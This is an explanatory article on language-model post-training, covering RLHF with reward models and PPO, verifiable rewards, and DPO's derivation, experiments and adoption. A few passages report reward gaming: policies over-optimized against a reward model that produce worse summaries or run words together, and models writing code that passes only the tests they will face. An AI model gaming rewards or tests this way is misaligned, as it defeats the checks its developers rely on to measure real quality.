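# Simpler methods that replaced complex machinery in language-model post-training

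## The original pipeline of preference data, a reward model and PPO

Post-training is all the training a language model gets after it has learned to predict text on a large corpus. A model that has completed only that first stage is called a base model, and it continues any text it receives the way a web page might. Post-training makes it answer questions and follow instructions. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) illustrates the difference with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, correctly named George W. Bush, then went on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order, plant breeders' rights and a note on the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by post-training the same base model, gave only Bush's name and his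 dates in office.

Between 2019 and 2022, researchers at OpenAI, and then at Anthropic, developed what became the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare responses to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. A reinforcement learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), then adjusts the language model so that the reward model scores its responses highly. The full method needs four large networks at once. From 2023 on, simpler methods eliminated one or more of them.

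### The papers of 2019 to 2022

Researchers had applied reinforcement learning to text before, mostly with rewards computed by a formula, such as BLEU for translation and ROUGE for summaries, which both count words shared with a human-written reference. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) replaced the formula with a reward learned from people's choices, and used it to train a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. When the task was to continue a passage in a given style, labelers preferred a model trained with just 5,000 comparisons to the original 86% of the time. Summarization went less well, and even after 60,000 comparisons the models mostly copied whole sentences from the source, possibly because some labelers checked for copying as a quick way to judge accuracy.

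*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) kept the method but moved to models of 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters and put much more effort into instructing and monitoring the labelers. The training used 64,832 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. The 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries beat the human-written reference summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only imitated human summaries. Reinforcement learning for the 6.7-billion-parameter model took about 320 GPU-days, and the labeling took thousands of hours.

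In March 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) extended the pipeline from one task to whatever prompts OpenAI's customers wrote, producing InstructGPT. Labelers preferred the output of its 1.3-billion-parameter version to that of the plain 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. A month later, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) described Anthropic's own assistant, which was updated about once a week with new human comparisons.

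### Supervised fine-tuning

The pipeline begins with imitation. For InstructGPT, labelers wrote good responses to prompts, about 13,000 prompts in all, and the language model trained on them. This is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Write $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for the response, $y_t$ for its $t$-th token (a word or piece of a word) and $\pi_\theta$ for the model with parameters $\theta$. The loss is

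$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Minimizing this loss raises the probability that the model gives to each token in the demonstration, given the prompt and the tokens before it. The first stage of training uses the same loss, but this stage applies it to a small, carefully chosen set of texts. In reinforcement learning terms, $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, because it gives a probability to every possible response.

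Stiennon and colleagues list several limits of training a model to imitate demonstrations. The loss treats a wrong fact and an unlucky synonym alike, since both are just improbable tokens. It pulls the model toward every demonstration, including the poor ones. The model also trains only on text that people wrote, but in use it must continue its own text, including its mistakes. Results from Ouyang and colleagues suggest that the imitation loss was also only a rough guide to what labelers liked. After one pass over the demonstrations, their models got worse at predicting held-out demonstrations, but human ratings of the models' responses kept improving, so the team trained for sixteen passes.

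### Preference pairs and the reward model

In early experiments, Ziegler and colleagues found that labelers could not give consistent fine-grained scores and that comparisons carried almost as much information, so they showed labelers four responses and asked for the best. Stiennon's team used pairs. Ouyang and colleagues had about 40 contractors rank between four and nine responses to a prompt. Ranking is quicker per comparison because a ranking of $K$ responses contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, or 36 for nine responses. For Anthropic's assistant, according to *Constitutional AI* (2022), a later Anthropic paper, crowdworkers compared pairs of responses for helpfulness and for harmlessness in separate exercises. In the harmlessness exercise, they wrote prompts meant to draw out harmful responses.

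The reward model turns these choices into a score $r_\phi(x,y)$, a single number for a prompt and a response. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have used since the 1950s to rank competitors from the results of paired contests:

$$P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

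The probability that a labeler picks one response depends only on how far its score lies above the other's. Equal scores mean a coin toss, a gap of 1 means about 73%, and a gap of 3 about 95%. Training maximizes the probability of the choices that labelers made, where $y_w$ is the winner of a pair and $y_l$ the loser:

$$L_{\text{RM}}(\phi) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big].$$

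Training on each pair raises the preferred response's score relative to the other's, by a lot if the reward model has them in the wrong order and by very little if the preferred response already scores much higher. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding the same amount to the scores of all responses to a prompt doesn't change it. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and the OpenAI teams set it after training so that human-written demonstrations score zero on average.

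The reward model is usually a copy of the SFT model with its output layer replaced by one that produces a single number. It reads the whole response, and the score is its output at the final end-of-text marker. Its accuracy is modest. In a test that held out groups of labelers in turn, the InstructGPT reward models predicted about 72% of the choices of labelers whose data they had trained on and 70% of the choices of the held-out labelers. Labelers agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, so much of the remaining error is disagreement among people. Some of the error is systematic, though. The 6.7-billion-parameter reward model of Stiennon and colleagues was biased toward longer summaries. When labelers improved a summary by shortening it, the model scored the improved version higher only 62.6% of the time, while human evaluators preferred it 76.4% of the time.

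### Reward under a KL penalty

With the reward model fixed, the policy trains to produce responses that score well. The full objective has a second term:

$$\max_\theta \ \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\, r_\phi(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} \right].$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the SFT model. The logarithm compares a response's probability under the current policy with its probability under the reference model. Its average over the policy's own responses is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, a standard measure of how far one distribution has moved from another. A change to the policy therefore helps only if it raises the reward by more than it raises the penalty, which $\beta$ scales. At $\beta = 0.05$, a response that has become ten times as probable as before has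 about 0.12 points subtracted from its reward.

The penalty keeps some variety in the responses, but its more important purpose is to keep the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model was fitted, because the scores mean little elsewhere. Stiennon and colleagues tested this by training policies against one reward model with weaker and weaker penalties and asking people to judge the results. Light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, the predicted quality kept rising while the judged quality fell, until higher scores went with worse summaries. Bai and colleagues found that reward rises roughly linearly with the square root of the KL divergence, so each further unit of divergence adds less reward.

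$\beta$ is hard to choose. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same $\beta$ but different random seeds could end at quite different distances from the reference model, and for some experiments they added a controller that adjusts $\beta$ during training to hold a target distance. For InstructGPT, the penalty did not prevent drops in performance on public benchmarks such as reading comprehension. Ouyang and colleagues mixed some of the original text-prediction training into reinforcement learning, which recovered most of the lost performance and worked better than raising $\beta$.

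### The policy gradient and the baseline

The objective is an average over responses that the model itself samples, and one cannot differentiate through the act of sampling a word. The policy gradient gets around this. Fix a prompt, write $R(y)$ for the score of a response minus its penalty, and write the objective as a sum over all possible responses:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,R(y).$$

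The derivative of a logarithm gives $\nabla \pi_\theta(y) = \pi_\theta(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)$. Put this into the sum:

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,R(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)\big].$$

The right-hand side is an average, and a sample can estimate an average. So the recipe is to sample some responses, and for each one move the parameters in the direction that makes it more probable, by an amount proportional to its reward. (The penalty inside $R$ also depends on $\theta$, but the extra term this produces averages to zero, by the identity that follows.)

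Such estimates are noisy. Suppose the model chooses between two responses with equal probability, increasing a single parameter shifts probability from the second to the first, and the rewards are 11 and 10. Then $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ is $+0.5$ for the first response and $-0.5$ for the second, so a sample of the first gives a gradient of $+5.5$ and a sample of the second gives $-5.0$. Their average, $+0.25$, is the correct gradient, but a single sample is about twenty times too large in magnitude and has the wrong sign half the time.

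Subtracting a fixed number $b$, the baseline, from the reward cures this without changing the average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[b\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)\big] = b\sum_y \nabla\pi_\theta(y) = b\,\nabla\sum_y\pi_\theta(y) = b\,\nabla 1 = 0.$$

Probabilities always sum to one, so whatever the baseline adds for some responses it takes away for others. With $b = 10.5$ in the example, the first response gives $0.5 \times 0.5 = +0.25$ and the second gives $(-0.5)\times(-0.5) = +0.25$, so every sample is exactly right. Real cases are never this clean, but a good baseline is still close to the expected reward. The reward minus the baseline, called the advantage, is positive when a response did better than the baseline and negative when it did worse. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) proves in a general form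 that the baseline may depend on the prompt and on the part of the response already written. But it may not depend on the choice it is used to evaluate.

### PPO part by part

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues designed PPO for simulated robots and Atari games (*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, 2017), in which an agent acts, sees a new situation and acts again. To fit text into this form, RLHF treats each token as an action. The state $s_t$ is the prompt plus the tokens so far, and the episode ends with the end-of-text marker. Each token incurs its own share of the KL penalty, but the reward model's score is added only at the last token. The log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so the policy gradient is also a sum over tokens, and each token can have its own advantage.

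A second trained network, the critic or value model, supplies those advantages. It predicts the total reward still to come, $V(s_t)$, from the prompt and an unfinished response. It trains alongside the policy, minimizing the squared error between its predictions and the returns that the sampled responses went on to receive. In game-playing systems, the critic often shares most of its layers with the policy. Stiennon and colleagues gave it separate parameters because, with shared ones, the critic's early updates partly destroyed what the policy had learned in pretraining. They initialized it from the reward model, which had already learned something about what makes a response good. After training, the critic acts much like a reward model that gives a score at every token.

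**Generalized advantage estimation.** There are two obvious ways to work out a token's advantage from the critic. One looks a single step ahead. It asks how the prediction changed when the token appeared:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at that step and $\gamma$ is a discount on later rewards, which RLHF sets to 1. The alternative waits for the end of the response, adds up all the reward that came after the token, and subtracts $V(s_t)$. The 2015 paper joins them with a parameter $\lambda$ between 0 and 1:

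$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l\ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}.$$

At $\lambda = 0$, the advantage estimate is just $\delta_t$. At $\lambda = 1$ and $\gamma = 1$, the critic's intermediate predictions cancel in pairs, so the estimate is the actual remaining reward minus $V(s_t)$.

For example, in a three-token response with no KL penalty and a final reward of 1, the critic might predict 0.5 before the first token, 0.4 before the second and 0.8 before the third. The single-step differences, from each prediction to the next and from the last prediction to the reward, are then $-0.1$, $+0.4$ and $+0.2$.

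| $\lambda$ | Advantage of token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.10 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 0.95 | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

With $\lambda = 0$ the first token counts as a mistake because the critic's prediction dropped when it appeared. If the critic is right, this usefully locates the weak spot in a response that turned out well. If it is wrong, training pushes in the wrong direction, and more samples do not correct this bias because the error is in the critic. With $\lambda = 1$ the critic's accuracy does not affect the average direction of the update, but each token's advantage includes the randomness of everything that followed it, which adds variance. Values in between trade bias against variance. OpenAI's RLHF work and its reproductions set $\lambda$ to 0.95, so a change in the critic's prediction twenty tokens later counts for about a third of its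 full weight.

**The clipped update.** Generating text is slow, so PPO makes several updates from each batch of responses. After the first update the policy is no longer the one that produced the batch. PPO tracks the difference, token by token, with the ratio

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid s_t)},$$

which starts at 1, and maximizes

$$L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\Big],$$

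usually with $\epsilon = 0.2$. Take a token that had probability 0.30 when the policy generated it. If its advantage is positive, the objective rises with its probability up to 0.36 and is flat from there, so this batch gives no reason to go further. If its advantage is negative, the objective goes flat once the probability has fallen to 0.24. The minimum makes the rule one-sided. When earlier updates have moved a token the wrong way, however far, the unclipped term applies and the gradient still pulls it back.

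The clip and the KL penalty are easy to confuse because both keep the policy close to an earlier version of itself. The clip keeps it near the version that generated the current batch, which is only a few updates old and is replaced with each new batch, while the KL penalty keeps it near the SFT model throughout the run.

The 2017 paper's evidence for clipping comes from seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that an untrained policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. Repeated updates with no restraint scored −0.39, the best KL-based restraint scored 0.74, and clipping at 0.2 scored 0.82. The policies were networks with two layers of 64 units and random starting weights. A language model can already do the task tolerably well when reinforcement learning begins, so the robot results do not show how much restraint its updates need.

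One round of training, put together, goes like this:

1. The policy generates a response to each prompt in a batch, often several hundred.
2. The reward model scores the finished responses, and the reference model supplies the token probabilities for the KL penalty.
3. The critic predicts the remaining reward at every token, and the advantages follow from these predictions.
4. The policy takes several clipped updates on the batch, typically four passes, and the critic trains on the same data.
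5. The batch is thrown away and the next one begins.

### What it costs in memory

Four networks take part in that loop, two of which train. For a trained network the usual setup stores much more than the weights. *ZeRO* (2019), a paper on splitting large models across many GPUs, gives the standard count for the Adam optimizer with mixed 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic, and *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) itemizes the same total: 2 bytes per parameter for the weights, 2 for the gradients, 4 for a more precise master copy of the weights and 8 for the two running averages that Adam keeps. That makes 16 bytes. A frozen network needs only its 2 bytes of weights. For four networks of 7 billion parameters each:

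| Network | State | Bytes per parameter | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | trained | 16 | 112 GB |
| Critic | trained | 16 | 112 GB |
| Reference model | frozen | 2 | 14 GB |
| Reward model | frozen | 2 | 14 GB |
| Total | | | 252 GB |

SFT of the same model needs the first row and nothing else.

The count leaves out the activations, which are the intermediate results a network must hold until it has computed its gradients. These grow with the length of the responses and the size of the batch. The count also leaves out the cache of past tokens that makes text generation fast. Many systems generate text with a separate program that keeps its own copy of the policy's weights, which adds another 14 GB here. However, the total does not have to fit on one GPU. *ZeRO* describes how to spread most of it over several, though the total stays the same.

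One published run shows how tight memory can get. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model on eight 80 GB H100 GPUs. They split the gradients and optimizer data among the GPUs but kept a full copy of each model's weights on every GPU. By the count above, four sets of weights plus an eighth of the gradients and optimizer data take about 79 GB per GPU, which leaves almost no room for activations. They moved the reference model and the reward model to CPU memory.

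The account also assumes four networks of equal size, as in Stiennon's work. For InstructGPT, however, training a 175-billion-parameter reward model proved unstable, so Ouyang and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter one with policies of every size and initialized the critic from it. At 16 bytes per parameter, that critic takes 96 GB, a few percent of the 2,800 GB needed for the largest policy. The critic therefore adds a lot of memory only when it is about as large as the policy.

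The pipeline took more compute than supervised fine-tuning (SFT) but far less than pretraining. Reinforcement learning for InstructGPT's largest model used 60 petaflop/s-days (one is a quadrillion operations per second for a day), compared with 4.9 for SFT and 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3.

### What it costs in tuning

Unlike memory, the knowledge needed to make PPO work could not simply be bought, and for several years people outside the large laboratories had trouble reproducing OpenAI's results. Huang and colleagues set out to reproduce them on the Reddit summaries and wrote down the 25 details that mattered. Their table of settings for PPO has fourteen rows, compared with four for SFT.

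Many small implementation details can harm training without causing an error. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, has to be off. Otherwise, the same token gets a different probability each time, the ratio $\rho_t$ no longer starts at 1, and the KL penalty becomes unreliable. A common shortcut uses the end-of-text marker as filler for short sequences. Training then masks out the real marker along with the filler, and the model never learns to stop. The reward model's output is meaningful only at the end-of-text marker, so a response that runs out of room before producing one has no valid score, and the code has to assign it a fixed −1. OpenAI's code also rescaled the advantages in each batch to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, a step missing from the published equations in the RLHF papers.

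A PPO run can fail without any sign of it in the reward curves. Two of the runs with a 1-billion-parameter model drifted far from the reference model, to KL values of about 50 and 85, and reached a higher value of the objective, including the KL penalty, than the healthy runs. But GPT-3.5, which served as the judge, preferred their summaries to the human-written ones less than 20% of the time. The policy had learned to run words together without spaces.

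The same paper also contains the best evidence that the difficulty of PPO can be overstated. Once the details were right, one learning rate worked for SFT, the reward model and PPO at all three model sizes, with no search over settings, and the best 6.9-billion-parameter model won nearly 80% of its comparisons with human-written summaries. PPO therefore seems to need a correct implementation more than endless tuning, though a correct implementation is harder to get from a published description. The task was also more forgiving than training a chat assistant. The team chose summarization partly because it is easy to evaluate, and the responses were at most 53 tokens long.

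### Verifiable rewards

For some tasks, a program can compute the reward. If the prompt is a mathematics problem with a known answer, the program compares the model's final answer with it and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. If the task is to write code, the program runs unit tests. Lambert describes reinforcement learning with such verifiable rewards as the newest part of post-training, alongside SFT and preference training, and names Tülu 3 and DeepSeek's R1 as the models that introduced it to instruction-tuned systems and scaled it up for reasoning. Formula-based rewards such as BLEU and ROUGE are older than RLHF, and Ziegler and colleagues turned to human judgment because those formulas measured quality poorly. Checking a final answer measures quality much better, at least where correctness is most of what one wants, though a model can still reach the right answer by bad reasoning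 or write code that passes only the tests it will face. In the equations above, the program's output replaces $r_\phi(x,y)$. The preference data and the reward model are no longer needed, and the policy gradient, the baseline and PPO apply as before.

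## Direct preference optimization

Verifiable rewards replace the reward model only where a program can check the answer. For open-ended conversation, the training signal still comes from preference pairs, which the original pipeline uses only indirectly, through a reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., May 2023) introduced DPO, which trains the language model directly on the pairs, with a classification loss almost identical to the reward model's. DPO needs no separate reward model or critic, and the language model generates no text during training.

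### The best policy for a given reward

The derivation starts from the usual RLHF objective, reward minus a KL penalty. PPO approaches the maximum in many small steps. Earlier work had already shown, however, that the maximum has an exact formula if the policy may be any probability distribution over responses, whether or not a particular network can produce it. For one prompt $x$, dividing the objective by $-\beta$ turns it into a minimization:

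$$\min_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\log\pi(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x) - \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big].$$

Now define a new distribution by reweighting the reference model:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{Z(x)}.$$

The partition function $Z(x)$ is the sum of the numerator over all possible responses, so dividing by it makes the probabilities sum to one. By this definition, $\log\pi_{\text{ref}} + r/\beta$ equals $\log\pi^* + \log Z$, so the problem becomes

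$$\min_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi^*(y\mid x)}\right] - \log Z(x).$$

The first term is the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$, which is never negative and is zero only when the two are identical. The second term does not depend on $\pi$. The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$, which multiplies the reference probability of each response by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to one.

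Suppose the reference model gives two responses equal probability and one has a reward 0.3 higher than the other. At $\beta = 1$, the best policy picks the better response 57% of the time. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.1 weakens the penalty for moving away from the reference model and raises that figure to 95%.

The formula alone does not produce a usable model, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{249}$ possible responses of 53 tokens, the length of a short summary.

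### Replacing the reward with the policy

DPO uses the formula in the other direction. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log Z(x) + \log\pi^*(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big].$$

The term $\log Z(x)$ is still impossible to compute, but it depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so the term cancels:

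$$P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l\mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right]\right).$$

A language model can compute every probability on the right-hand side in one pass over the text. It remains to put the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of $\pi^*$ and to maximize the probability of the choices that labelers actually made. Define the implicit reward of a response as

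$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big],$$

which is positive for responses that have become more probable than under the reference model and negative for those that have become less probable. The DPO loss is then

$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big].$$

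This is the reward model's loss with the implicit reward in place of the score $r_\phi(x,y)$, which is why the paper is subtitled "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model".

Rafailov and colleagues prove that a ratio of probabilities can express any reward, up to a shift that depends only on the prompt, provided the reference model gives each response some probability. Subtracting $\beta\log Z(x)$ from any reward gives a function with exactly the form of $\hat r_\theta$. The subtraction shifts the rewards of all responses to a prompt by the same amount, so it changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy.

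DPO and RLHF have the same solution in the ideal case where preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, the pairs cover all possible responses, and both optimizations reach their optimum. Real datasets contain only a few responses per prompt, and the DPO loss acts directly on just those, so the two methods can produce quite different policies.

### The gradient and a worked example

Write $m$ for the margin, the implicit reward of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. The derivative of $-\log\sigma(m)$ is $-\sigma(-m)$. The reference model is frozen, so only the policy's own log-probabilities contribute to the rest:

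$$\nabla L_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\,\big(\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

A step against this gradient raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. The weight in front is the probability, under the implicit reward, that a labeler would pick the rejected response. It is close to 1 when the model badly misranks the pair and close to 0 when the model ranks it correctly by a wide margin.

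In this example, $\beta = 0.1$ and changes in log-probability are in nats, the units of the natural logarithm, so a gain of one nat multiplies a probability by about 2.72. Training starts with the policy equal to the reference model, so both implicit rewards are zero and the loss is $\ln 2$. If the preferred response then gains 2 nats and the rejected one loses 1, the implicit rewards are $+0.2$ and $-0.1$, and the margin between them is 0.3. The table adds two more cases, a pair that moved the wrong way and a pair the model has learned thoroughly.

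| Change for preferred response | Change for rejected response | Margin | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| +2 | −1 | 0.3 | 0.554 | 0.426 |
| −1 | +2 | −0.3 | 0.854 | 0.574 |
| +10 | −20 | 3.0 | 0.049 | 0.047 |

The loss depends only on the difference between the two changes. If the preferred response's log-probability falls by 5 nats and the rejected response's falls by 8, the loss is the same as in the second row.

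The role of $\beta$ is also visible here. For the implicit reward to give the right ranking a probability of 95%, the two changes must differ by about 29 nats at $\beta = 0.1$ but by only about 6 at $\beta = 0.5$. A larger $\beta$ therefore lets the loss fall with a smaller move away from the reference model, which is what a stronger KL penalty does in RLHF. (Twenty-nine nats is less drastic than it sounds. A response of 200 tokens gains 15 of them if each token becomes about 8% more probable.)

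The weight is essential. Rafailov and colleagues also tried unlikelihood training, which raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, but gives every example the same weight. Log-probabilities have no lower bound, so the easiest way to keep improving that objective is to make the rejected response ever less likely. On the summarization task, the resulting model wrote a word or two about the post and then repeated "when" until it reached the length limit.

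### What DPO removes from the pipeline

A complete DPO run is short enough to list:

1. Start from the SFT model and keep a frozen copy as the reference model. If the pairs came from some other, unavailable model, first fine-tune on the preferred responses, so that the reference model gives reasonable probabilities to text of that kind.
2. Run the reference model over both responses in each pair and record their log-probabilities.
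3. For each batch, compute the same log-probabilities under the policy, then the margins and the loss, and update the policy.

The DPO loss takes about half a dozen lines of code. DPO removes the separate reward model and its training run, the critic, the advantage estimates, the clipped ratio and the slow step in which the policy generates new responses. It keeps the preference data, the SFT stage, the reference model and $\beta$.

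The derivation also suggests that DPO can do without a critic because its implicit reward already has the baseline term $\beta\log Z(x)$ subtracted. Omitting this term from the KL-penalized objective does not change the optimum, but it makes the policy gradient noisier. Rafailov and colleagues point out that PPO has to estimate such a baseline with a critic, which can be hard to train, and that setting the average score of human demonstrations to zero amounts to a crude single-sample estimate.

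By the earlier accounting for models of 7 billion parameters, the policy needs 112 GB and the reference model 14 GB, so DPO takes 126 GB, compared with 252 GB for the PPO pipeline. Computing and storing the reference log-probabilities in advance reduces this to 112 GB, the same as SFT. For a dataset of 64,000 pairs, that means storing 128,000 numbers, which take only about half a megabyte. Lambert, in the chapter *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, puts the saving from this step at half of peak memory, but that would be true only if a model in training took no more memory than a frozen one. With gradients and optimizer data included, the saving is 11%. Activations take additional memory, as before, and each training example now contains two responses.

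### The original experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks, with models of at most 6 billion parameters.

In the first task, GPT-2-large had to continue the opening words of a film review so that the review came out positive. A sentiment classifier replaced human labelers. The fine-tuned model wrote four continuations for each of 25,000 openings, and the classifier's scores turned each set of four into six preference pairs. Since the classifier was also the true reward, the team could measure the exact reward each method obtained at each KL distance from the reference model. They made 22 training runs with different settings and evaluated the policy every 100 steps. DPO reached a higher reward than PPO at every KL distance, even when PPO received the classifier's true scores instead of a learned reward model's. This is the cleanest of the three comparisons because both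 methods optimize the same measurable quantity and no judge is involved. But the prompts were only two to eight tokens long, and the model was small even by 2023 standards.

The second task was summarizing Reddit posts, using the human comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. DPO and PPO started from the same fine-tuned version of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. GPT-4 compared their summaries with human-written ones. DPO won about 61% of the time and PPO 57%, each at temperature zero, where the model always picks its most probable next token. At higher temperatures, which make word choice more random, PPO's win rate fell as low as that of the base GPT-J, while DPO's fell much less. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, DPO's summaries beat the reference summaries 36% of the time and PPO's 26%.

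For the third task, single-turn conversation, the team trained Pythia-2.8B, another open model, on 170,000 dialogues that Anthropic had published. GPT-4 judged the DPO model's answers better than the dataset's preferred answers more often than not. DPO also roughly matched best-of-128 sampling, which takes much more compute because it generates 128 answers and returns the one that a reward model scores highest. The only PPO model available for this dataset was a public one, and the team found no prompt or temperature that made it better than the base Pythia model. They therefore used best-of-128 sampling as a rough proxy for PPO, so the experiment shows that DPO works for dialogue but not how it compares with a competent PPO run.

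The PPO run on summarization may also have been poorly implemented. A year later, on the same Reddit task, a careful reproduction by Huang and colleagues won nearly 80% of its comparisons with human-written summaries. Their base model and judge were different, so the 80% and 57% figures are not directly comparable, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that a better PPO implementation would have narrowed or reversed DPO's lead.

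Apart from the sentiment task and one human study, all these results depend on GPT-4's judgment. Rafailov and colleagues checked that judgment against people's by having both compare summaries from DPO, sampled at a temperature of 0.25, with summaries from PPO, sampled at zero. Human raters preferred DPO's summary in 58% of 272 judgments, with a margin of error of at least six points. GPT-4 preferred it 54% of the time when the prompt mentioned concision, but only 47% when it did not, which put PPO ahead. The team used the prompt that mentioned concision for its main results because its results were closer to the human raters' overall. On individual pairs, GPT-4 agreed with a human rater 67% of the time, about as often as two raters agreed with each other.

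That makes GPT-4 a tolerable substitute for a human rater, though its judgment in a close comparison can depend on how the question is worded. It could also be plainly wrong. In one published sample, the prompt was "what is 7 plus 2". The DPO model answered nine, then rambled about an invented method of arithmetic. GPT-4 chose the dataset's preferred answer, 11, on the grounds that it was direct and accurate.

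### Adoption, 2023 to 2025

The method did not catch on at once. An early forum post, *Direct Preference Optimization in One Minute*, set up a prediction market on whether a frontier laboratory would adopt DPO before 2025 and called for someone to reproduce the results. A commenter guessed that nobody had yet tested whether it scaled better than RLHF. According to Lambert's 2024 lecture *Life after DPO*, more than four months passed between the paper's release on 29 May 2023 and the first models that drew wide attention. He attributes the delay to a search for suitable data and the right settings, above all an unusually low learning rate. The original default was $10^{-6}$, and the value that became standard was about half that.

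The breakthrough was Zephyr, a chat model with 7 billion parameters from Hugging Face. Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, in *Zephyr* (2023), wanted a method that required no human annotation and no sampling during training. They started from Mistral 7B, an open base model from Mistral AI, and first fine-tuned it on about 200,000 conversations written by GPT-3.5. For the preference pairs they used UltraFeedback, a public set of 64,000 prompts, each with four responses rated by GPT-4. They took the highest-rated response as the preferred one and picked the rejected one at random from the other three. They ran DPO with $\beta = 0.1$ and a learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$, a fortieth of the rate they used for supervised fine-tuning.

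Zephyr's training runs typically took two to four hours on 16 A100 GPUs, or less than three GPU-days. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues needed about 320 GPU-days of reinforcement learning for a model of similar size, although hardware and software had improved by the time Zephyr was trained. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 marks answers to two-part questions from 1 to 10, Zephyr scored 7.34. Meta's Llama 2 Chat, which has ten times as many parameters and was trained with RLHF on a large amount of human feedback, scored 6.86.

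An ablation in the same paper shows DPO's own contribution more clearly. After one pass of SFT, the model scored 6.64 on MT-Bench, and one pass of DPO on top of that raised the score to 7.00. Another pass of SFT instead of DPO, using only the preferred responses from the same data, lowered it to 6.19. DPO without any SFT reached only 4.76, and the model never properly learned the format of a conversation. On AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 compares answers with those of an older OpenAI model, DPO raised the win rate from 85.7% to 86.1%, well within the margin of error. Tunstall and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 favors long answers and models trained on its own output. GPT-4 had also supplied the preference labels, so Zephyr was trained on the preferences of the same model that judged it. The team did not address safety.

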